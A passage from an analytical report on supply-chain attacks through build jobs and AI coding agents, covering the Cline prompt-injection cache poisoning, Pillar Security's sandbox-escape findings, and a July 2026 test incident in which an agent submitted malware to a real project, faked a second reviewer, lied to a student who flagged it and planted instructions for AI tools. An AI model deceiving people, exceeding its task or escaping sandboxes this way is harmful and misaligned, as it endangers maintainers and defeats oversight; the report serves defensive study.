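Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and general techniques and used a language model to carry out the attacks. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although an ordinary script could also respond quickly. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a linked throwaway account that tried the same technique on a test repository a month earlier. BoostSecurity found signs of deliberate preparation there, but also of somebody reusing public training material.

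The March attackers may not be the same people. Their malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua finds the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but acknowledges that the label could be false. The stolen credentials link the two attacks more firmly than any evidence about who carried them out.

The build job at Trivy would have run a proposal in the same way whether it came from a person, a script or an AI agent. Automation has more effect on the number of attempts, because it makes trying many projects easy.

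### Cline: from a public issue to a release

The vulnerable jobs at Trivy and Datadog processed files from pull requests. Cline is an AI coding agent that developers install on their own machines, and its vulnerable job processed the text of public issues. Cline's maintainers added this build job on 21 December 2025, using an AI agent to sort incoming issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent would read it. The job was not supposed to publish anything.

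On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline on npm, the main download site for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's post-mortem, quoted in skybrian (2026), the release differed from the previous version only by a script that ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

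The two jobs shared a *cache*, a store of files that a build system keeps so that later jobs don't have to download or rebuild them. Willison (2026) explains that Cline's issue-sorting job and its nightly release job kept their downloaded packages in a cache under the same name. Text in an issue could therefore lead the agent to alter cached files that the release job would later load while holding the publishing token.

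So the sorting job's lack of publishing rights gave little protection. In Biba's terms, the job read a stranger's text, which has low integrity, and could then write to a store that a high-integrity job read from. His low-water mark policy would have removed the job's right to write to that store as soon as it read the issue. A reviewer would have had trouble noticing the alteration, because cached packages don't appear in a pull request.

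According to Willison, somebody privately reported the flaw to Cline, and the company did not deal with the report promptly. By the time of the attack, Cline had removed the issue-sorting job but hadn't revoked the publishing credential, according to isotope13, which catalogues attacks of this kind. The same thing happened at Trivy a month later, when the attacker made harmful releases after the maintainers had repaired the job that exposed the credentials. A project that finds a flaw like this has to assume that somebody has already used it, and replace every secret that the job could have exposed, directly or through another job.

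Cline said the release delivered no malicious code, which is true in a narrow sense because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. skybrian objects that installing it "doesn't seem benign to me", which seems right, since users had not asked for another AI agent on their machines and whoever held the token could have published something much worse. Cline reported no access to user data and no compromise of its source code or editor extensions.

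### How common these attacks are

hackerbot-claw ran code in five of the seven repositories in StepSecurity's count, but that doesn't mean most projects are vulnerable. Cohen found that the account went after prominent projects where it had identified a specific weakness. Outsiders may also miss successful attacks, because much of what happens inside a build leaves no public trace.

A larger campaign in November 2026 began differently, with stolen credentials. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Their code ran in more than 1,800 of these repositories and sent secrets to the attackers. The stolen accounts already had permission to change the projects, so the campaign is weak evidence of how often a stranger's proposal can run with privilege, but it does show how much attackers value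 the secrets in build systems.

Hamsen and colleagues found more than 10,000 public build jobs that used Anthropic's coding agent, which gives some idea of how many projects could have a problem like Cline's. They did not estimate how many of those jobs read text from strangers, or how many share a cache with a release job.

### Separating jobs by privilege

GitHub mainly advises keeping proposed code away from secrets. A project can often do this with the ordinary trigger, and it can split more complicated builds. The maintainers of the invented calendar library would replace their single job with two. One would test both proposed and merged code without the release key. The other would start only after a merge and load the key to publish.

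Splitting the job takes work, and it's easy to let the test job affect the release job by accident. If the release job publishes files that the test job built, a stranger's code may have altered them. GitHub therefore tells maintainers to treat files from another job as untrusted data when their contents could come from a fork. The calendar project would be safest building the library again from the merged source, though this takes extra machine time on every release. Projects that run builds on their own machines also need to isolate those machines and not reuse them between jobs, because something the first job leaves behind may affect the second.

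If untrusted jobs get no secrets, some tests cannot run on outside proposals. GitHub's examples are reports that need a private download site and checks that have to log in to another service. A maintainer can run such tests after reading the change, or wait until after the merge, when a failure is more awkward to fix. The Apache Software Foundation advises its projects to avoid the privileged triggers altogether, but recognises that maintainers want them, mostly so that a job can write something back, such as a label or a comment, when a proposal comes from a fork.

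A job that needs some rights can still be given fewer of them. Datadog recommends giving a secret only to the step that uses it and replacing permanent tokens with short-lived ones. These measures would have mattered at Trivy, where the exposed token covered the whole organisation and may have stayed valid for weeks. They also take staff time. Datadog adapted a tool that issues short-lived tokens and removed unused secrets from thousands of repositories, which is more than most volunteer projects could manage.

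In response to attacks like the one on Cline, GitHub has since June 2026 let jobs that outsiders can trigger read the main branch's cache but not write to it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would apparently have broken the link between Cline's two jobs, since anybody could start the first one by opening an issue. Affected jobs still finish, but they can't save what they have downloaded. Maintainers who want the time savings can add a trusted job that fills the cache. They can also turn the restriction off for a particular job, but that brings the risk back.

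### Blocking by default and asking for approval

Many of these precautions depend on maintainers understanding a subtle difference between two triggers, and the wrong note at Trivy shows that even people who work on security can misjudge their own job. GitHub (2026) has therefore begun to make the dangerous arrangement harder to create, releasing a version of its standard tool for fetching code in June 2026 that blocks common unsafe uses with the privileged trigger. This version would probably have stopped the job at Trivy if the maintainers had adopted it. It would probably not have helped at Datadog, where the attack needed only a file name. It also can't protect a job that fetches outside code in some other way, and maintainers can override the block.

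A stricter policy blocks the privileged trigger by default in public repositories that have no rule for it. GitHub scheduled enforcement for 2 December 2026, after a period in which maintainers could see which jobs the policy would stop. Projects that use the trigger safely, for example only to add labels, have to write a rule that allows it or lose that automation. A maintainer in a hurry might allow the trigger without checking the job, leaving the project no safer than before.

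Projects can also require a maintainer to approve outside code before any job runs it. This comes closest to making review a condition of running code, and at Datadog it would have kept the command from running while the AI reviewer worked. The main drawbacks are delay and the demand on maintainers' attention. Newcomers have to wait for a maintainer before they can find out whether their fix passes the tests, and GitHub has already added a setting that skips the equivalent wait for its own coding agent. The maintainer has to read scripts and settings as well as the fix, without test results to help. GitHub lists approval among the protections of the ordinary trigger, chiefly to stop strangers from wasting computing time, and relies on withholding secrets to prevent theft. Approval by a maintainer who has only glanced at the change would be a poor substitute for withholding them. A rule about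 outsiders also would not have stopped the attackers of November 2026, who used stolen accounts belonging to people the projects already trusted.

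## Coding agents, July 2026: files in a project folder that other programs run

A project can require approval before its servers run outsiders' code, but a developer's own machine rarely has such a rule. The developer starts an agent in a project folder and keeps working there with an editor, a terminal and a version-control program. These programs run with the developer's rights, and so does the agent unless a sandbox restricts it. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven flaws in the sandboxes of four well-known products.

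### A writable folder on a protected machine

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets it write only inside the project folder. OpenAI's Codex works this way on a developer's machine, with network access off by default (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Anthropic's Claude Code has the same default limit on writing, but its commands can read most of the computer (Anthropic, *Sandboxing*).

The operating system enforces these limits. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, explains why this matters in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. An application can inspect a command before it starts but can't track what the command does afterwards, and agents constantly run scripts that start other programs. A limit set by the operating system covers those programs too.

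A sandbox also spares the developer from approving every command. Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. The project folder is a natural boundary for the agent's write access, because the agent has to write there to do its job and version control makes most edits easy to undo.

The sandbox may cover less than a developer expects. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. In the code editor Zed, according to its *Sandboxing* documentation, the sandbox does not cover the editor itself, its version-control client, the normal terminal or the language servers (background programs that check code as the developer types).

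Some files in a project folder determine what other programs run. An editor's task settings name programs to start, and version-control settings can name helper programs. A language tool may look in the folder for an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. In an example from Zed's documentation, the agent changes a build file, and the developer later builds the project in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox.

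The sandbox enforces Biba's rule on writing, but nothing enforces his rule on reading, so the editor still follows instructions in files that the less trusted agent may have changed.

### What Pillar Security found

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe flaws they found and reproduced over several months in Codex, the AI code editor Cursor, and two Google products, the command-line agent Gemini CLI and the editor Antigravity. An attacker would typically begin with a prompt injection in a document, bug report or outside package that the agent reads.

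| Product | Kind of file or program involved | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings for hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Version-control data that the editor reads | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Python interpreter in the project folder | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Codex | A version-control command on a list of safe commands | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
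| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A container service on the same machine | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Editor task settings | Rated hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | Operating-system features that the sandbox left available | Rated hard to exploit |

The researchers say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That describes four of the seven cases well: the three that affected only Cursor and the one involving Antigravity's task settings. The other three have more to do with what the agent could run or contact directly, and they need different fixes.

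The problem wasn't new to Cursor. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a vulnerability record from February, already describes an escape from its sandbox involving version-control hooks.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports, citing the news site Neowin, that Google did not patch either flaw.

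The attack does need that extra step, but developers routinely open strangers' projects, and attackers already exploit this habit. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, after which the editor ran a task from the folder. GitHub scored two of the Cursor flaws at 8.5 and 7.7 out of 10, according to entries in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) and *CVE-2026-73217* (2026). Both scores already factor in that the user plays some part in the attack. Google's rating looks too reassuring by comparison, although the comparison is loose because the Cursor flaws are not identical to Antigravity's.

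### What an agent can run, what it can write, and what trusts the result

Cohen and colleagues separate three questions that people tend to merge when they ask whether an agent has a sandbox.

The Pillar researchers recommend a sandbox that forbids everything except what the agent needs, because a sandbox that blocks a list of dangers works only if somebody has thought of every dangerous feature in the operating system. Lists of safe commands have a similar weakness, since the same command can do very different things depending on its options and settings. NVIDIA treats such lists as a backup to the operating system's limits.

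The agent may also be able to use another program to run things for it. A container service, which starts packaged programs in their own environments, often has wide rights over the machine and carries out requests from whoever can contact it, much like the compiler in Hardy's story. Zed stops sandboxed commands from contacting such services. Anthropic warns that access to one is in effect access to the whole machine, but the usual container tool doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. A developer whose project depends on containers therefore has to give up some of the protection.

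What can the agent write? This is the easiest question, because the answer is a list of folders that the operating system can enforce.

A coding agent's vendor doesn't know which other programs will act on the files the agent writes, because that depends on the editor, extensions and tools each developer has installed. A settings file that does nothing on one laptop may start a program on another, or on the same laptop after the developer installs a new extension. Even thorough tests of the sandbox itself won't reveal these dependencies.

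A sandbox can't restrict programs it doesn't cover, but it still keeps an agent from editing files elsewhere on the machine or, with network access off, from sending out what it reads. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an agent which writes the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place".

### Why a pull request comes too late

Suppose the maintainers of the invented calendar library want to support a new version of their programming language. One of them asks an agent running on their laptop to raise the version number in the project's build file, which also lists commands that prepare the project for testing. The agent has a good reason to edit this file, but a bad edit could cause a program to run.

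The agent writes its edits straight to disk, and this one is not yet in a pull request, where ordinary code review would examine it. Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that if automatic reloading is on, the edits might run before the developer can review them. According to Cohen and colleagues, another program reads the file microseconds after the agent writes it.

Half an hour later the agent opens a pull request, and a careful reviewer rejects a suspicious line in the build file. The rejection keeps the line out of the project's main copy, and perhaps away from its build servers, but it can't undo whatever the line has already done on a laptop that may hold the release key. The first premise of the argument for review fails here because the line ran before anyone reviewed it.

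Some files never reach a pull request because developers normally leave them out of version control. Personal settings and locally installed interpreters are two examples, and the Cursor flaws include cases involving both.

The maintainer could approve each edit before the agent saves it. This would put review in the right place but bring back the prompts that the sandbox removed, and NVIDIA expects people to start approving those without reading them. Codex can ask an AI reviewer, instead of a person, to approve requests to cross the sandbox boundary, but an edit to the build file stays inside the boundary, so it produces no request.

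### Write-protected settings

Several vendors make certain files in the project folder read-only for the agent. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists editor settings, agent settings, and version-control hooks and configuration as protected, and developers can't remove these from the list. Codex protects version-control data and its own settings folders. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* also protects the settings of a development container, which is a packaged working environment.

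Vendors differ on whether a developer can approve exceptions. Cursor's agent may change configuration files if the developer approves. NVIDIA would let the agent's own settings be changed only by a developer editing by hand, even if the developer would approve the agent's edit. Zed applies a similar rule to version-control data while a command is in the sandbox. The strict rule seems right for these files, because agents seldom need to change them and it removes the chance that a tired developer approves a harmful edit.

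Build files are harder to protect. They are an ordinary part of the project and appear on none of these lists, so the agent can change both the version number and the commands without asking. If a vendor did protect build files, the maintainer would have to type in the new version number. That would be easy to do once, but agents edit build files whenever they add a package or a test, and a maintainer who pastes in the agent's text each time is no longer reviewing it. A finer rule might let the agent change the version but not the commands. It would need a tool that can parse each build format, and many build files are programs that mix settings and commands.

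Rules that list file names and locations can also miss a file that does the same job elsewhere. One of the Cursor flaws got past such rules.

### Trust prompts

Microsoft's editor VS Code keeps an unfamiliar folder in restricted mode until the developer says they trust it. This mode turns off agents, tasks, debugging, the terminal and many extensions, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. It is a good way to read a stranger's project without running it. Cursor has the same feature but leaves it off by default. Cursor's restricted mode breaks its AI features, and the company recommends a basic text editor for untrusted projects.

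For the calendar library, the trust prompt comes too early. The maintainer has to trust their own project before the agent will run. The editor saves that choice for the folder, and if the maintainer has trusted a parent folder, the choice covers everything inside it. When the agent edits the build file a month later, the editor shows no new prompt, even though the risk comes from the folder's contents, which keep changing.

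According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips any hook whose definition has changed until the developer reviews it. If the same rule applied to the build file, the maintainer would review the new version number and any new command at the right time, before the next build. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the scripts that the definition refers to. If the maintainer approved a build file that runs the test script, the build would keep running that script no matter how often the agent rewrote it.

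The Datadog researchers found other project settings that could start programs in Codex and Claude Code once the developer had trusted the folder, even before the first request to the agent. They advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

### Recording what the agent wrote

Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools record whether the developer, the agent or the original project created each file, and which program outside the sandbox then read it. Pillar sells a product that does this, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. OpenAI keeps logs of its own use of Codex to audit what the agent did, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

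Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that the editor's list of an agent's changes doesn't include everything changed by commands, scripts and outside tools. A reliable record therefore has to come from the operating system or something else beneath the editor.

The record on the maintainer's laptop might show that the agent changed the build file at 10:02 and that a language tool read it a moment later. If the release key were then stolen, investigators would know where to start, but the record alone would not have prevented the theft.

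A stricter tool could refuse to act on files the agent wrote until someone reviewed them. In a project where agents write most of the code, the rule would soon cover nearly every file, and the maintainer would probably switch it off. Recording the last version a person approved would help more, because the tool could then ask only about changes made since then.

### Helper programs under the agent's limits

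NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts. If a language tool then reads the altered build file and runs a harmful command, the command can do no more than the agent could have done. Biba's low-water mark policy has a similar effect. Sandboxing the editor handles trust better than any list of protected files, because nobody has to predict which file will start which program.

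To make the legitimate edit, the agent raises the version number. The helpers pick up the change, and the build proceeds without the release key. But the new language version has to come from the internet, so the maintainer must allow a download site. NVIDIA suggests allowing a short list of known sites and requiring fresh approval each time for any other, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the tool remembers.

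Developers also use their editors to reach private packages, other projects and online services. Programs started from the agent's files can use any exception developers make for this work. The arrangement protects the maintainer only while they work inside it. If they build the library in a separate terminal outside it, the build file runs with all their rights.

### A disposable virtual machine

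A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA prefers virtual machines to ordinary containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system, where a flaw could let an agent's code escape. Deleting the machine after each task also removes any secrets or harmful files that have built up in it. Codex's cloud version uses isolated containers, and OpenAI removes the secrets needed for setup before the agent starts work.

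*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that controls how an agent's finished work returns to the developer. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, and the agent's changes come out as a patch, a file that describes them. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, checks each changed file against a policy and signs a record of the decision. Nothing goes into the developer's folder unless every file passes. Files that control later runs, such as editor tasks and settings for server automation, also need the developer's explicit consent.

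An early version of the system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which covered technical controls such as whether the machine had no network connection. They did not test whether developers give consent wisely.

This defence suits the build setting best. The agent can change the version, build the library and run the tests as often as it likes, but it can't reach the laptop's files or the release key. The maintainer can read the patch before any program on the laptop reads the new file, so review comes before the crossing again. The maintainer still has to know where to look. Ghosh's list of sensitive files includes the settings of some build tools, but an ordinary build script would need only the policy's approval. Ghosh also says that an intact record doesn't prove the work was correct or harmless.

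Once the maintainer accepts the patch, the next build on the laptop runs the file with the laptop's rights. Building in the virtual machine as well would avoid most of that risk, provided the release key is kept outside it. Ghosh's test run took 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the machine, so the delay need not be long. A volunteer may find it harder to keep using the virtual machine when running the tests directly on the laptop would be quicker.

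## The UK AI Security Institute incident, July 2026: an agent asks a maintainer to merge malicious code

In July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, an agent tried to put harmful code into an open-source project. It had no rights in the project, so it had to ask for the change by opening a pull request. When somebody objected, it invented a second person to argue for the change. By contrast, the sandbox flaws that Pillar Security published the same month could let an agent's files run before anyone had read them.

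### A simulated network with a real internet connection

AISI tests what attackers could do with new AI models. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a task, such as finding protected data. The July exercise compared an existing range with a new one, and seven models made a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

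AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents didn't break out of a sandbox to get it. AISI also switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The institute said both choices were common practice in such tests.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

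A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the runs live for this kind of behaviour.

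### A mistaken target and an invented reviewer

According to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), Mythos 5 at first followed the rules of the exercise in the most serious run. After its attempts to breach the simulated network failed, it noticed that a machine on the network sometimes contacted GitHub, and it planned to get harmful code into a project that the machine might download.

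The agent searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and chose a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the task, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a small network-scanning program. Deutscher writes that the simulated machine used this project, but the evidence showed only that something on the range contacted GitHub, as millions of computers do.

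The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change that contained malware, presenting it as a crash fix. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. After a member of the public warned that the change was harmful, the agent denied it and created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it meant the comment to look like independent feedback.

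The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The technical report's timeline covers 34.5 hours. According to Anthropic's analysis, as quoted by Deutscher, the run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. The agent was still pressing the maintainers at that point.

Unlike the XZ Utils attacker, Mythos 5 had no record of useful work in the project, and it tried to make up for this by using a second voice to support its request. Scientific American reports that AISI called the sequence its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an AI agent against a real person.

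### The student and the maintainer

The member of the public was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he was looking for open-source projects to contribute to, to improve his GitHub profile. He came across the pull request by chance.

Demir was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for examining suspicious code. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to the technical report, so the harmful code did run and work. Demir then posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware.

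The two accounts replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the explanations "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Claude, the chatbot from the company that made Mythos 5, to check his suspicions, and stood by his warning. Until AISI contacted him, he assumed he was arguing with a human hacker, because the other side was plainly lying to him.

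The creator of myNetwork eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI says a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but the messages Reuters examined suggest that Demir found it and the maintainer decided to reject it. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so it's unclear whether they had already noticed the problem or would have accepted the change without Demir's warning.

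### Two strangers against one

The agent couldn't merge anything itself, so its change could enter the project only if a maintainer accepted it. The first premise of the argument for review held on that route, because someone examined the code before it could run with the rights of the program's users. The maintainer refused the change.

The agent attacked the premise about independence by endorsing its own code from a second account. That account had no rights in the project either, so the endorsement could work only by persuading somebody. A maintainer can't tell from two comments that one agent wrote both. Ignoring the opinions of unknown accounts would have meant ignoring Demir, who was also a stranger to the project. Counting opinions would have given the wrong answer, because two accounts said the code was safe and one said it was malware. Demir's claim was better because anyone could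 check it by examining the code in isolation.

The agent also left a message, made to look automated, telling other AI agents that somebody had approved the change. The message might have misled an AI agent that learned the state of a project by reading its discussions, but it would not have misled a tool that relied on GitHub's own record of approvals. This is a good reason to keep merge decisions in a record that commenters can't write to.

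The agent could change the project only if a maintainer accepted its pull request, but it also tried to reach people's machines directly. It sent files to the maintainers and planted instructions for AI coding tools. The project contained a settings file for such a tool, so the project's maintainer probably used one. If the tool had obeyed the planted instructions, harmful code could have run on the maintainer's computer without a merge.

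### A tired maintainer, or none

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. This seems right for myNetwork, since Demir might not have been reading strangers' pull requests in July if one of his internship applications had succeeded.

Without him, the maintainer would have seen an apparent fix for a crash, with a note from its author that it was ready to merge. A tired volunteer who wanted the crash fixed might well have accepted it. The project may have had few checks on such a decision. Mythos 5 observed that the maintainer's own pull requests were merged within about a minute of being opened, which AISI's researchers later treated as normal for somebody working with AI tools. That speed suggests that nobody else had to approve a change, though the maintainer might have reviewed a stranger's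 pull request more carefully.

Automatic merging would make little difference if a maintainer still had to approve each change. If a change needed only to pass the tests, the harmful code could have entered the project before Demir saw it, because malware can pass every test. A project could also let an AI reviewer approve changes, and the outcome would then depend on what that reviewer caught.

A mistaken merge would probably have done little damage. Mythos 5 cited download counts of two or three per release, and the simulated machine had no connection to the project. A widely used project would have more people reading its pull requests, though the XZ Utils case shows that wide use doesn't guarantee careful review.

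Agents could make up for a low success rate by trying many projects. If a tired maintainer accepted a harmful change like this one 2% of the time (an invented figure), an agent that approached 50 such maintainers, each deciding independently, would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on this kind of attack, told Reuters that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of such attempts. The July agent concentrated on one project, so its behaviour is not evidence that agents already target many.

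An agent can also produce a detailed rebuttal in moments, but a person then has to spend time checking it while worrying about having accused an innocent contributor. Demir's account is the only direct evidence of how this pressure felt to a reviewer. He resisted it, but he had already seen what the code did.

### Was the maintainer "simulated"?

AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the model's behaviour on 23 October 2026. They shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing the incident.

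During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the harmful change. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from that summary and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

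Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the situation, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, though with so few replays the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. AISI hadn't told the agents in July to avoid manipulating people, because earlier experience suggested that trained models didn't need that instruction. Adding it would have been easy, but the instruction isn't a safe substitute for restricting internet access.

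Järviniemi and colleagues also asked directly whether the maintainer was real. They judged 15 kinds of argument in the answers to be clearly invalid. The table gives some that Mythos 5 used.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a settings file for an AI coding tool | 90% | Many human developers use such tools |
| Machines on the range look up GitHub and other common services | 86% | This has no particular link to the maintainer |
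| The project or profile invites contributions | 49% | Open-source developers often do this |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger | 17% | It makes the same assumption |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The argument about strangers is the most troubling. The model correctly reasoned that nobody running a proper exercise would authorise such an attack. It should have concluded that the attack was out of bounds, but instead it concluded that the victim must be fake.

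All the invalid arguments supported the answer that let the task continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks. They describe their evidence for this cause as indirect because they lacked details of the training.

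Anthropic's researchers proposed a "momentum" hypothesis, which Deutscher quotes, that the model's notes and past actions implied somebody had approved what it was doing. This fits the replays well, since they began mid-attack and an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack. The hypothesis explains less about how the attack started. In separate simulations, AISI gave Mythos 5 notes that described only failed attempts at the challenge, and it still went on to attack outsiders in most runs.

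A model's explanations can also mislead anyone who relies on them to review its actions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public download site while stating that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed this incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that check actions live and can block them caught such behaviour reliably. Other copies of Mythos 5 were also much better at recognising a real system when they saw each piece of evidence without the earlier reasoning. Reviewers may therefore do better to examine a change before reading the agent's account of it.

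In that assessment, Anthropic also corrected its July statement that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to AISI's study, which depends largely on the models' written reasoning and answers.

### Other models in 100 simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios to find out whether the July behaviour was isolated. In each one, they gave a model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and recorded whether it tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the challenge. An AI system simulated everything the models could reach.

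| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or scope |
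| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst, but it was not the only model to do this. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring in light of the last column, because a model that stops when it can't open an account might continue if opening one were easier. Opus 4.8's true rate is probably higher than measured, since three quarters of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

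GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. The attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

Anthropic's later models may have had low rates because their training improved, or because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports the training explanation. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the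 improvement to training.

The models did much worse in a different simulation, in which Anthropic recreated a challenge that had no permitted solution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. The results differ so much between the two sets of tests that it is unwise to treat any of these percentages as a property of the model alone.

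### Nine runs out of 43

The July counts are an even poorer guide to how often agents do this in ordinary work. Nine of 43 is about 21%, but those runs involved one kind of task, and some agents picked up material that others had left. AISI says it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI's own choices made the behaviour more likely. The agents could freely reach real people and had no filters, and in a number of runs faulty instructions implied that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in such a set-up attacked real targets. But the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

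The institute also stresses that the public can't buy these models in the configuration it tested. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but less so about the organisations Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that these organisations get the model without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

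AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access. These measures would probably have stopped the July agent before it reached myNetwork, whatever it concluded about the maintainer.

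Searches of past records suggest that serious cases are rare. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier test transcripts and had seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own research, training and testing, and found its four known incidents but no others as serious. These searches cover mostly internal work, and an earlier Anthropic search had missed one of the four, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the coding agents that now send pull requests to strangers' projects every day.

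## How often human reviewers find security flaws

The malicious change offered to myNetwork failed because one reader happened to find the malware in it. Researchers measure reviewers' recall, the share of real flaws they find, by planting known flaws in code, asking developers to review it and counting the flaws each person finds.

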